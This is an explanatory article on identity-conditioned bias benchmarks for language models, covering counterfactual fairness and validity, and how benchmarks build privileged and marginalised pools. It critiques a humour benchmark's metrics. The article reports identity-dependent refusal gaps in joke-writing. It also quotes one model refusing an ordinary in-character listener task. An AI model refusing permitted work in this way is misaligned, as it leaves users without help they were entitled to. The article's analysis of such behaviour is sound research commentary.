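# Identity-conditioned benchmarks: how privileged and marginalised attribute pools are built, and whether the results are valid

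## What is an identity-conditioned benchmark?

An identity-conditioned benchmark tests a language model by varying the demographic identity stated or implied in a prompt and measuring how the model's output changes. Researchers use these benchmarks to look for bias, meaning that a model advises, judges or refuses people differently because of their race, sex, age, wealth or another social characteristic.

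Suppose a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks a model for a yes or no answer to "Should I go to the doctor?" In one version of the prompt, a stored note before the question reads "User is a Black male". In the other, the note says "White" instead of "Black", and nothing else differs. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran prompts of this kind, along with questions about starting salaries and legal rights, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. A difference between one pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model's replies usually vary somewhat from run to run, so researchers compare the share of "yes" answers each group gets over many questions.

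A difference between the groups counts as bias only if identity should not affect the answer. A question about prostate screening, for example, should get different answers for men and women. Tonneau and colleagues therefore used only health questions for which the right advice does not depend on race or gender, included every factor that can legitimately affect pay in the salary prompts, and chose legal situations whose lawfulness does not depend on who is asking.

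A benchmark is usually a set of test items plus a metric, which a research community shares to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. Many identity-conditioned tests are single studies rather than shared standards, but they also have test items and a metric, and they raise the same questions about what the score means.

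An *attribute* is one dimension of identity, such as race, age or wealth, and it takes one of several values. A *profile* is the combination of values that a prompt gives to one person, such as "Black, female, old, poor" for four attributes. An *attribute pool* is the list of values from which a benchmark draws, and the pools that matter most here are those that benchmark designers label privileged or marginalised. In the joke benchmark from *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), the privileged pool for sex contains "male" and the marginalised pool contains "female" and "nonbinary". An *identity swap* changes the identity in a prompt and keeps the rest of the text fixed.

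The *identity cue* is whatever signals the identity to the model. The stored note above is an explicit label. Tonneau and colleagues also used a first name (the note gives the user's name as Tyrone), a dialect (the question is translated into African American Vernacular English) and a conversation history (earlier exchanges with a user from the group precede the question). Some designs vary both the cue and the group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) crosses three groups, Black, Singaporean and White, with two cues, a stated profile and a dialect, to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the cue.

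### Where the identity sits

In the weight-loss prompt, the identity belongs to the user. It could instead belong to someone else mentioned in the prompt, and what a difference in output can show depends on which person has the identity.

When the identity belongs to the user, a difference in replies is evidence that some people get worse or different help from the same product. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness to the user first-person fairness. They contrast it with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks or assesses. They study the first kind because people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so they could take the first message of a real chat and regenerate the replies under other names.

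In résumé screening, the identity belongs to the candidate the model judges. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models a job posting and a candidate profile and asked for a one-word decision on whether to offer a phone screen. Each candidate had a twin with the same education, work history, age and gender, but a different name, drawn from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. The prompt casts the model as the hiring manager and doesn't give the user's identity. A difference in decisions between twins supports a claim about discrimination in that decision. Economists have long tested human employers in a similar way, by sending them fictitious applications built on the same principle. The test gives no direct evidence about how the model would treat the same candidate asking it for advice.

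A third option is to give the identity to the model. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, opened each session with "From now on, you are a" followed by a role such as a race, a religion or a profession, and then set tasks like planning household chores or writing database queries. A difference in results shows that the label changes the model's behaviour, perhaps because the model associates the group with more or less skill. This matters to anyone who deploys a model under a persona, and it may reveal a stereotype. But it is weak evidence about how the model treats members of the group, because nobody with that identity receives the model's output in this test. The baseline also has no role prefix, so a drop below it mixes the effect of the identity with the effect of playing any role. Comparing one role with another is closer to an identity swap.

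Persona research covers both the user's identity and the model's, which are easy to confuse. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, from personalisation, where the model adapts to its user's persona. In a prompt, the difference can be as small as "You are" versus "I am". *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) includes both formats in a typology based on 63 published studies. In either format, the person is usually a *synthetic persona*, an invented individual defined by a profile.

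Finally, the identities can belong to the parties in a conversation or conflict that the prompt describes. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Each post is rewritten in four versions, covering every combination of male and female narrator and other party. A model that favours women may excuse a narrator because she is a woman, or it may blame a narrator more because the other party is a woman. Changing one party's gender at a time separates these two effects. Swapping the two parties' identities, as the humour benchmark does with speaker and listener, measures whether the direction of the exchange matters, but not which party's identity caused the difference.

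### Counterfactual fairness, the idea behind the swap

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would be the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the person's other observed features, $U$ for background factors that none of the observed features cause, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction that would result if $A$ took the value $a'$ and $U$ stayed the same. For a person with features $x$ and actual attribute value $a$, fairness then requires

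$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. To check it, one starts with a real person, works out what their background factors are likely to be, changes $A$, lets everything that $A$ causes change with it, and predicts again. The odds of each prediction should be what they were.

The phrase "everything that $A$ causes" is important, and Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race also drive red cars more often, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour charges this group more, even though it never looks at race. If a driver's race changed but their aggressiveness did not, their likely choice of car would change, and so would their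 price. The pricing rule is therefore unfair.

An ordinary identity swap would miss this, because changing the race on the insurer's form but not the colour of the car leaves the price the same. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the protected attribute does not cause, but popular statements of the idea tend to omit that restriction. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), for example, describes a loan decision that should stay the same after a change of race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant".

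Most language-model tests use a narrower form of counterfactual fairness, which Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) call counterfactual token fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They replace one identity word with another, turning "Some people are gay" into "Some people are straight", and require that a classifier $f$ give the two sentences nearly the same score: $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. They acknowledge that the method only changes words in a text and does not address the harder question of what it would mean to change a person's race, which critics of the swap pursue further. They also point out that some pairs, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals, should not get matching scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a classifier that detects abuse ought to score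 them differently.

Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals. Silva (2024) defends this point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* against a claim that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. The difference matters for benchmarks because most headline scores are averages. If a model judges 100 pairs of matched job candidates and prefers the White candidate in ten pairs and the Black candidate in ten others, the average gap is zero, even though the decision changed with the name in twenty pairs. Some of those changes may be noise, which is a reason to run the same prompt more than once.

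### Three assumptions that go by the name of independence

Intersectionality is the idea that a person's identities act together. For example, the treatment of Black women cannot be worked out from the treatment of Black people and the treatment of women alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term.

Benchmark designers who put several attributes into one profile have to decide how those attributes relate to each other. Calling the attributes "independent" can mean at least three things.

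*Independent sampling* means that the benchmark draws each attribute of a profile without regard to the others, although the attributes are correlated in the population. Suppose that half of a population is old and half is rich, but only 10% of people are both old and poor because older people tend to be richer. Independent draws will make 25% of the profiles old and poor, two and a half times the true share. Some designs break such correlations on purpose, crossing every value of each attribute with every value of the others to separate the effect of age from that of wealth. It is a mistake, however, to read an average over these profiles as an average over people.

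*Additivity* is about effects on the output: the effect of two identities together equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that a screening model invites 50% of White men, 46% of Black men and 47% of White women. The separate effects are −4 and −3 points, so additivity predicts 43% for Black women. If the model invites 38%, there is an *interaction* of −5 points. In general, with $y_{00}$ for the reference group, $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$ for one change each and $y_{11}$ for both,

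$$\text{interaction} = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}.$$

Whether two effects "add up" depends on the scale, so a claim that they do is incomplete without naming it. Sharma and colleagues test for an interaction between the narrator's and the other party's gender in the log-odds of blame, where additive effects multiply the odds. If each of two changes halves the odds of a favourable decision, starting from 50%, one change brings the rate to 33% and both bring it to 20%. These effects are additive in log-odds. In percentage points, two drops of about 17 would have left 17%, so the same data show an interaction of about +3 points.

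*Separability* is the assumption that one attribute can change without changing what the others mean. Replacing "female" with "male" in the profile "female, feminist" leaves the second word in place, but people regard male and female feminists differently, so the swap changes more than sex.

None of the three guarantees another. A benchmark's profiles could match census proportions exactly and its results could still show strong interactions. The results could also show perfectly additive effects for labels that are not separable.

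### Kinds of validity

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) draws on measurement theory in the social sciences to describe four steps from a concept to a score. For the weight-loss question, the concept might be racial bias in medical advice. The second step is to make the concept explicit, for instance as unequal rates of recommending care to people with the same symptoms. The third is to choose a scoring procedure, here counting the yeses, and the fourth is to apply it to a set of prompts. Truong and colleagues think the second step gets too little attention, and that researchers often jump from a vague worry about unfairness straight to a metric.

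Validity differs from reliability, which is the consistency of results under similar conditions. Gao and colleagues set their models to always pick the most likely answer, so a repeat run should give nearly the same results. That consistency doesn't show that a one-word verdict on a fictitious profile measures hiring discrimination.

*Construct validity* concerns whether a higher score reflects more bias in the model or something else. For example, a model might become more cautious in general when a stored note mentions race. A gap between its responses to labelled and unlabelled prompts would then be weak evidence about its view of any group. Eriksson and colleagues list problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws that critics find in AI benchmarks.

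A result has *external validity* if it holds for other prompts, models, groups and countries. Tonneau and colleagues restrict their study to Black and White, male and female identities in the United States, partly to keep legal and economic conditions constant. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves open whether the results would hold for caste in India, for example.

*Ecological validity* is the degree to which a test resembles the people and situations its conclusions are about. For an identity-conditioned benchmark, it depends on whether people actually use the model the way the test does, and whether the test represents the people who do. Batzner and colleagues argue that judging this requires first naming the task and the population of interest. A finding might hold across many sets of artificial prompts and still poorly predict how the model behaves in real chats, where users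 seldom state their race or insist on a one-word reply.

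## How is such a benchmark built and scored?

The humour benchmark of Kim and colleagues is a good example because it has most of the parts that other identity-conditioned benchmarks use: sentence templates, identity swaps, an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) and two attribute pools, one privileged and one marginalised. Humour also suits the method because people take the same joke differently depending on who tells it to whom, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned some of those expectations.

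The benchmark has three tasks. In Task 1, a model receives a request to write a joke and either complies or refuses. In Task 2, it reads a joke and judges whether the speaker meant harm. In Task 3, it plays the listener and reacts. The five models in Task 1 were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. Grok 4 Fast replaced Grok 4 in Task 3.

### Task 1: refusing to write a joke

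Task 1 uses 33 identities in ten categories. Religion and sexual orientation have five identities each; race and disability have four; sex, nationality and profession have three; and age, body and economic status have two. Each identity is paired as speaker only with targets in the same category, including itself. A category with $n$ identities therefore gives $n^2$ ordered pairs, so race has 16 and religion has 25. The ten categories give 121 pairs in total. In 33 of these, the speaker jokes about their own group. The other 88 form 44 two-way comparisons, such as a White speaker joking about a Black target compared with a Black speaker joking about a White target.

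Kim and colleagues wrote 80 request templates, half of them benign and half malicious. One malicious example is "Write a joke from a lawyer that attacks a janitor for being lazy". A benign example is a request for a harmless observation about the target's spending habits. As a baseline, each template also has a version that names the target but no speaker. Each model receives 121 × 80 = 9,680 requests with a speaker and 33 × 80 = 2,640 without, which is 12,320 per model and 61,600 across all five.

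The templates differ in who they give the speaker's identity to. Some ask for a joke "from a" member of the group, which gives the identity to a fictional character. Others open with "I am a", which gives it to the user, or "You are a", which gives it to the model. These set-ups support different claims about bias, but the published refusal rates average over them.

The judge, GPT-4o, counts a reply as a refusal if it doesn't contain the joke the user requested. Replacing a cruel joke with a kind one therefore counts as a refusal, even if the model never says no, but a model can lecture the user and still be counted as complying if it then tells the joke.

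Write $R(A \to B)$ for the share of requests that a model refuses when speaker $A$ jokes about target $B$. The *asymmetric refusal rate* is the difference between the two directions:

$$\text{ARR}(A,B) = R(A \to B) - R(B \to A)$$

For wealthy and poor people, this gap is 43.8 percentage points across the five models. Each direction has 400 requests (80 templates times five models), so the models refused about 175 more jokes by wealthy people about poor people than the other way round. The gap is 43.5 points for able-bodied and disabled people, 32.7 for White and Black, 31.0 for straight and gay, and 24.8 for male and female, but only 3.5 for Christians and atheists. The paper's headline figure, that models refuse jokes by privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often", is easy to misread as a ratio, but it is almost certainly the percentage-point gap for one model and one pair, since 67.5%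 is exactly 54 of 80 templates.

ARR measures a model's consistency between the two directions, not its caution, so a model can score zero by refusing every request or by writing every cruel joke requested.

The *speaker effect* compares a request that names a speaker with the baseline that does not:

$$\text{SE}(A \to B) = R(A \to B) - R(\varnothing \to B)$$

GPT-4o refuses jokes about Black people 10 percentage points more often when the speaker is White than when the request names no speaker, a difference of 8 templates out of 80. When a fat speaker jokes about fat people, GPT-4o refuses 45 points less often than when no speaker is named, a difference of 36 templates. Every model except Grok refuses less often when people joke about their own group, and this holds for all 33 identities. Grok's refusals barely depend on the speaker.

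Kim and colleagues present the Task 1 results as a finding about speakers: models respond more harshly to privileged ones. Their two metrics, put together, suggest something else. Substituting the speaker effect into the definition of ARR gives

$$\text{ARR}(A,B) = \big[\text{SE}(A \to B) - \text{SE}(B \to A)\big] + \big[R(\varnothing \to B) - R(\varnothing \to A)\big].$$

The left bracket is the part of the gap that comes from naming the speakers. The right bracket is how much more often the model refuses jokes about $B$ than about $A$ when no speaker is named.

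Models refuse skinny people's jokes about fat people substantially more often than fat people's jokes about skinny people. Averaged over the five models, the published speaker effects show that naming a skinny speaker lowers refusals of jokes about fat people by 8.5 points, while naming a fat speaker lowers refusals of jokes about skinny people by 2 points. The speaker effects therefore narrow the gap by 6.5 points. The gap comes entirely from the target, because the models refuse jokes about fat people more often than jokes about skinny people whoever is speaking, and this target effect is slightly larger than the gap.

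Something similar probably explains most of the wealth gap, because the speaker has no significant effect in either direction of the wealthy–poor pair in any model. With 80 templates, however, an effect of 15 points can miss significance, so the speaker may still contribute something. For race, naming a White speaker raises refusals of jokes about Black people by 5 points on average, while the asymmetry is 32.7 points. The models do treat the groups differently, but ARR alone cannot distinguish a model that refuses more often when certain groups are the target from one that refuses more often when the speaker is privileged.

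### Task 2: guessing what the speaker meant

Tasks 2 and 3 hold the joke fixed and change only the people. The joke set contains 400 *identity-agnostic* jokes, which target no social group, and 737 jokes that each disparage one specific group. To find the disparaging jokes, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label an existing corpus of jokes, picked 1,224 candidates with a single target, and had seven trained annotators inspect them.

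Of the disparaging jokes, 119 target Black people, 88 target homosexual people, 72 target women and 21 target men. None target White or rich people. Kim and colleagues wanted to include such jokes for balance but found too few in existing data.

Because of this absence, swapping the speaker and listener can turn an insult into self-mockery. When a White speaker tells a Black listener a joke about Black people, an outsider is mocking the listener's group. After the swap, a Black speaker tells a White listener the same joke about the speaker's own group. A model that judges the first version more harshly might be responding to the speaker's privilege, or to the convention that people have more licence to joke about themselves. For race and wealth, there are no disparaging jokes about the privileged group that would separate these explanations. The identity-agnostic jokes don't have this problem,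 so they give cleaner evidence.

The Task 2 prompt is one line of context in which a person with one identity tells the joke to a person with another. The model must answer with two words. One describes the style of humour: affiliative (meant to bond), aggressive, self-enhancing or self-defeating. The other describes the intent: benign, malicious or a third option meaning "uncertain".

*Difference-based bias*, or $B_{\text{diff}}$, compares the intent answers in the two directions. The published figures fit a scoring of +1 for malicious, 0 for uncertain and −1 for benign. With $\bar{s}$ for the average score over the same set of jokes,

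$$B_{\text{diff}}(A,B) = \bar{s}(A \to B) - \bar{s}(B \to A).$$

A positive value means that models rate $A$'s jokes as more malicious than $B$'s. When the speaker is able-bodied and the listener is physically disabled, the models label 46.2% of the jokes malicious, against 21.4% when the roles are reversed. If almost every other answer is "benign", moving one percentage point of answers from benign to malicious changes the score by 0.02, so the bias should be about 2 × (0.462 − 0.214) = 0.496. The reported value is 0.501, so the rare "uncertain" answers contribute very little to the bias. The largest possible value is 2.

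The other pairs, all with identity-agnostic jokes, point the same way:

| Speaker → listener | Judged malicious | Judged malicious in reverse | $B_{\text{diff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied → physically disabled | 46.2% | 21.4% | 0.501 |
| Wealthy → poor | 51.5% | 31.2% | 0.397 |
| White → Black | 39.2% | 25.6% | 0.291 |
| Straight → gay | 32.5% | 19.8% | 0.257 |

When asked about the style of identical jokes, models label the humour self-defeating 27.5% of the time if the speaker is poor and 14.4% if the speaker is wealthy. The intent score doesn't show this difference. The leniency towards poor speakers therefore comes with a stereotype that poor people put themselves down.

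Kim and colleagues were most surprised by jokes about a group to which neither the speaker nor the listener belongs. When a White speaker tells a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, models call it malicious 73.1% of the time, against 44.3% when a Black speaker tells it to a White listener. The gap is 28.8 points, compared with 13.6 for identity-agnostic jokes, and they conclude that identity cues amplify the bias. However, some of the increase reflects the jokes themselves, which are nastier and so get more malicious verdicts in both directions, which leaves room for a larger gap. The size of the increase also depends on the scale. The White speaker is 1.65 times as likely as the Black speaker to get a malicious verdict on these jokes and 1.53 times as likely on identity-agnostic ones, which is only a small increase, but the gap in log-odds roughly doubles.

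Stating the majority label may also affect the results, because people usually leave it out. They often write "Black president" but seldom "White president". In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki and colleagues (2026) suspect that this habit creates artificial gaps in tests built from templates. A prompt that spells out "White", "straight" or "able-bodied" is unusual, and the label may lead a model to treat the joke as being about the difference between the two people.

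### Task 3: playing the listener

In Task 3 the model plays the listener. The prompt contains character profiles for the listener and the person telling the joke, and an instruction to reply realistically in character. Each exchange takes place in one of four settings: no stated relationship, two friends at a casual dinner, a boss speaking to a subordinate over lunch, or a subordinate speaking to a boss.

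A *single* profile has one attribute (sex, race or wealth), and a *complex* profile has ten. GPT-4o then scores each reply from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The main results are based on two of them. *Humour acceptance* is how well the listener takes the joke, and *social sensitivity* is how aware the listener seems of possible bias or offence in it.

Across 118,400 replies, average acceptance is 3.07 when a privileged speaker addresses a marginalised listener and 3.65 in the other direction. Average sensitivity is 3.57 in the first case and 3.06 in the second. All five models show the same pattern, with an acceptance gap that ranges from 0.42 points for DeepSeek to 0.79 for Grok. Claude's acceptance is low for almost every joke, averaging 1.73 and 2.19 in the two directions. Because each joke appears in many conditions, the replies are not independent, and Kim and colleagues sensibly advise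 readers to look at effect sizes more than p-values.

They read the gap as stricter judgement of privileged speakers. But the swap also changes the listener, who is the character the model plays. The scores would look the same if models simply tended to write marginalised characters as easily offended.

The abstract describes the result as ratings up to 1.5 points higher in "social harm", but none of the three criteria measures harm. The closest is social sensitivity, which scores the listener's awareness, and a listener can object strongly to a harmless joke. That scale also has a gap larger than 1.5. With complex profiles and no stated relationship, Grok's replies average 4.4 in one direction and 2.2 in the other.

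Kim and colleagues also claim that workplace hierarchies amplify the effects of privilege and that friendship softens them. Their averages for humour acceptance, over all five models, don't bear this out:

| Setting | Privileged speaker, marginalised listener | Marginalised speaker, privileged listener | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 3.41 | 3.99 | 0.58 |
| Subordinate to boss | 2.67 | 3.25 | 0.58 |
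| Boss to subordinate | 3.17 | 3.69 | 0.52 |

The models rate jokes less favourably at work, especially when a subordinate tells them to a boss. This effect is about the same whichever person is privileged, so the gap between the two cases hardly changes. On social sensitivity, the gap is widest among friends (0.60, against 0.41 and 0.43 in the other settings).

The number of attributes matters much more. Averaging the published scores over models and settings gives an acceptance gap of about 0.4 of a point with single profiles and about 1.2 with complex ones. The gap widens almost entirely because acceptance falls when the model plays a marginalised listener, from about 3.3 with one attribute to 2.4 with ten. Acceptance stays near 3.6 when the model plays a privileged listener.

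If we count only jokes whose target matches the listener's identity, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok are slightly less accepting when the listener has a complex profile, and GPT-4o and Gemini are slightly more accepting. Kim and colleagues call the first group of models conservative and the second lenient. The differences are at most 0.3 of a point, and the simple and complex profiles probably match different jokes, since a joke about Muslims, for example, can match a listener with ten attributes but not one whose only attribute is sex, race or wealth.

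A further doubt is whether refusals were scored as listeners' reactions, as happened in one published example. The joke is a rude pun on the name of the restaurant chain Chipotle. With single profiles, the man hearing it calls it clever wordplay and defends the food. With complex profiles, the listener is an old, blind, Mexican woman, but the chatbot refuses the task. Its reply begins "I do not feel comfortable reproducing that response" and goes on to mention offensive jokes about specific groups. The judge gave this reply 1 for humour acceptance, 5 for social sensitivity and 4 out of 5 for staying in character. Elsewhere in Task 3, Kim and colleagues excluded 16 DeepSeek outputs as refusals. If many refusals stayed in the data, part of the drop in acceptance with complex profiles comes from a safety filter reacting to a prompt full of identity labels, and is little evidence of how the model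 expects such a listener to feel.

### The ten attribute pools

The complex profiles draw on these pools:

| Attribute | Privileged pool | Marginalised pool |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | female, nonbinary |
| Race | White | Black, Asian |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual | homosexual, transgender |
| Religion | Christianity | Jewish, Muslim |
| Nationality | American | Mexican, Chinese |
| Body | average stature | overweight, short stature |
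| Age | young | old |
| Health | abled | blind, deaf |
| Ideology | mainstream ideology | feminist, vegan |
| Wealth | rich | poor |

In the published example, the privileged speaker has all ten values from the middle column, and the marginalised listener has all ten from the right column: female, Black, homosexual, Jewish, Mexican, overweight, old, blind, feminist and poor. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues also describe a ten-dimensional privileged profile facing a ten-dimensional marginalised one.

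Under that rule there is only one privileged profile, because every privileged pool has a single value. Eight of the marginalised pools have two values and two have one, which gives $2^8 = 256$ marginalised profiles. If the attributes could combine freely, eight of them would have three values and two would have two, for $3^8 \times 2^2 = 26{,}244$ profiles. The complex condition can use 257 of these, just under 1%. It excludes the other 25,987, which mix privilege and disadvantage, as most real people do. For example, it cannot include a rich Black American man or a poor White Christian woman.

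All ten attributes change together between the privileged and marginalised profiles. A model that reacts only to race would show a gap between the two, and a model that reacts just as strongly, but only to wealth, would show the same gap. The complex condition can't distinguish these models because none of its profiles is both White and poor. Averaging over all 256 marginalised profiles can't isolate the difference between Black and White either. It could show whether models treat feminists differently from vegans, or Black people differently from Asian people, because those values vary while the rest stay fixed.

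The single profiles only partly make up for this, because they cover three of the ten attributes in Task 3. The effects of religion, nationality, body, age, health, ideology and sexual orientation on a listener's reaction still can't be separated. Changing one attribute of the privileged profile at a time would fix this, and would take only ten more profiles if each attribute gets one alternative value. Kim and colleagues do mix the pools in a small supplementary analysis of sex with wealth and race with sex, but that analysis uses the Task 2 questions.

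Some entries in the pools are odd. "Transgender" is listed under sexual orientation, although it describes a person's gender, and a transgender person may be straight, gay or neither. Replacing "heterosexual" with "transgender" therefore leaves the person's orientation unstated and changes their gender instead. "Feminist" and "vegan" are listed as marginalised ideologies, and so are treated as marginalised in the same way as being blind or poor. Their counterpart is "mainstream ideology", which nobody would use to describe their own views, and what counts as mainstream depends on the country and the decade.

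The contrast for body also changes between tasks. Task 1 contrasts "fat" with "skinny", while Task 3 contrasts "overweight" with "average stature", a phrase that normally refers to height. Combining the two tasks' results would therefore mix comparisons with thin people and comparisons with people of average height.

The joke data may partly explain the choice of values in the marginalised pools. Of the 18 values, 14 also appear as targets in the set of disparaging jokes, including "transgender", which is listed there under a joint heading for sexual orientation and gender. "Vegan" appears as a sample ideology in the instructions for labelling the jokes, though the final set contains no vegan jokes. The marginalised pool therefore looks much like a list of people mocked in internet jokes. Being mocked overlaps with being marginalised but is not the same thing, and the set also includes jokes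 about men, Christians, Americans and the young, whom the pools treat as privileged.

Kim and colleagues describe the sorting as a simplified binary framing common in fairness research, and say the assignments are "not normative claims". That caveat is fair, but the sorting still affects the results, because the labels determine which direction counts as "privileged to marginalised" and therefore which replies go into each average.

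### Stated limits and retired models

Kim and colleagues list three limitations. They tested a few proprietary models and no smaller or open-source ones. Their controlled swaps leave out much of the nuance and spontaneity of real conversation. Their jokes come from existing corpora and do not cover the full range of cultures or languages. They defend the controlled design by arguing that it isolates the effect of identity in a reproducible way. This argument is stronger for the single profiles than for the complex ones, where the design isolates only the combined effect of ten attributes.

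The *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that accompanies the paper shows that the researchers did not report how they recruited or paid their annotators. This is another limitation because the annotators decided which jokes disparage a group, and people from different groups may disagree about that.

The choice of models has dated quickly. Kim and colleagues say they wanted the models most likely to be used in real, high-stakes applications. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Haiku as 19 February 2026, five months before the paper appeared at the ACL conference in July, and requests to the model on Anthropic's own platform now fail. Anthropic has since released Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. GPT-4o, which was both a tested model and the judge, will shut down on 14 January 2027, according to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A developer's post titled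 *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite unavailable to new users* quotes an error message from Google to that effect, and notes that Google's documentation describes the model as the most budget-friendly of its family. The scores thus describe models that vendors have since replaced, some of which were the cheaper versions even when new. Finding out how current models handle the same jokes would require running the benchmark again with a new judge.

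## Who decides which groups are privileged?

Kim and colleagues sorted the attribute values in the humour benchmark into privileged and marginalised groups themselves, following what they describe as common practice in fairness research. Other designers draw on employment law, earlier benchmarks, software defaults, published lists of stigmas or the people concerned. Most of these sources help designers choose attributes, but few establish which value of an attribute is the privileged one.

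### Where the groups come from

Two of the best-known bias benchmarks based their categories largely on US employment law. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) covers nine categories of bias, narrowed from the list of protected categories kept by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took most of its nine categories from the same agency. Both also cover physical appearance and socioeconomic status, which federal employment law does not protect as such. The law mostly protects attributes rather than particular groups, so a White worker can sue for race discrimination just as a Black worker can. Age is an exception, because the federal statute covers only workers aged 40 and over. Someone therefore still has to decide which groups, such as "Black" and "White", go in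 which pool.

In CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers in the United States decided which groups were advantaged and which were disadvantaged. Each wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed as few words as possible to make it about a contrasting advantaged group. One writer changed a complaint about "gross old people at the beach" into one about gross young people. Five other workers checked each pair, and 1,508 of about 2,000 passed. The checkers judged whether a stereotype was present, which sentence was more stereotypical and whether the wording matched. They did not have to agree that the first group was disadvantaged, so that judgement was largely the writer's. The benchmark's score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%. Nangia and colleagues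 acknowledge that the data only represents biases widely recognised in the United States.

BBQ has no fixed pools. Its authors wrote each question template around one documented stereotype, and accepted research articles, news reports, Wikipedia pages and personal blogs as documentation. The stereotyped group is the "target" and the other group is the "non-target". In a question about drug use, the target is a Black man and the non-target is an Asian man. In a question about HIV, the target is a gay man and the non-target is a lesbian. The basic bias score is

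$$s = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{answered}}}\right) - 1,$$

where $n_{\text{answered}}$ counts the replies that pick one of the two people instead of "unknown", and $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts those that fit the stereotype. If 60 of 80 such replies fit, the score is 0.5. Exchanging target and non-target would make it −0.5.

This is a better design than two fixed pools, because a group can be the target of one stereotype and the comparison for another. Its coverage still depends on what could be documented and labelled. Some templates use first names and surnames to signal race. The benchmark gives its Asian characters English first names, which are less common among South Asians, so it leaves out South Asian names, and no question in the race category specifically targets them. Its list of Middle Eastern names had to be compiled from Wikipedia, because the US census often counts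 people of Middle Eastern descent as White.

In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) consulted the groups concerned to build HolisticBias, a dataset of nearly 600 descriptors, such as "Deaf" or "Asian-American", across 13 attributes. The researchers first brainstormed terms and used software to find related words. More than two dozen people then added terms and gave feedback, including experts on disability language and members of Black, Latinx, Asian American and LGBTQ+ communities. The title quotes a chatbot's reply to a user who mentioned being hard of hearing, which a test for hostile stereotypes would probably miss. Consultation also has limits, because the results depend on who takes part. Smith and colleagues say their list has only a handful of nationalities and the most basic terms for race, all in US English. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) built a multilingual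 version in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* and acknowledge that it inherits these gaps.

SocialStigmaQA, another question-answering benchmark, takes its groups from a list of 93 stigmas that psychologists compiled for the United States. The list includes traits that discrimination law largely ignores, such as facial scars, but no privileged traits, so a designer who wants a privileged pool has to invent one.

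Fairness software, by contrast, defines only the privileged group. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit from IBM, predates most tests of chatbots and works on tables of data about people. According to AIF360's *Base Class* documentation, the user lists the privileged values of each attribute, and the software codes those as 1 and everything else as 0. It also has defaults for popular datasets, such as "White" and "Male" as the privileged values in the Adult income data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) notes that a large share of fairness papers use the same three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. AIF360 supplies defaults for all three, so many researchers can adopt its choice of privileged groups without ever considering it.

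### The same group on both sides

US courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica published data on thousands of people COMPAS had scored. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) codes men and White people as privileged in this data, "in line with previous work", but AIF360 codes women as privileged by default. The page for a newer AIF360 loader confirms this and warns that the number codes for sex are "opposite the convention of other datasets". The older documentation lists the same default, but a usage example a few lines below makes men privileged.

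AIF360's documentation doesn't explain why women are treated as privileged in COMPAS, but the likely reason is that the favourable outcome is not reoffending, and women are rearrested less often. In this sense, the privileged group is the one with better outcomes in the dataset. Germino and colleagues seem to use the word for a group's general position in society. Both senses are common in fairness research, and the difference is easy to miss because they usually apply to the same group.

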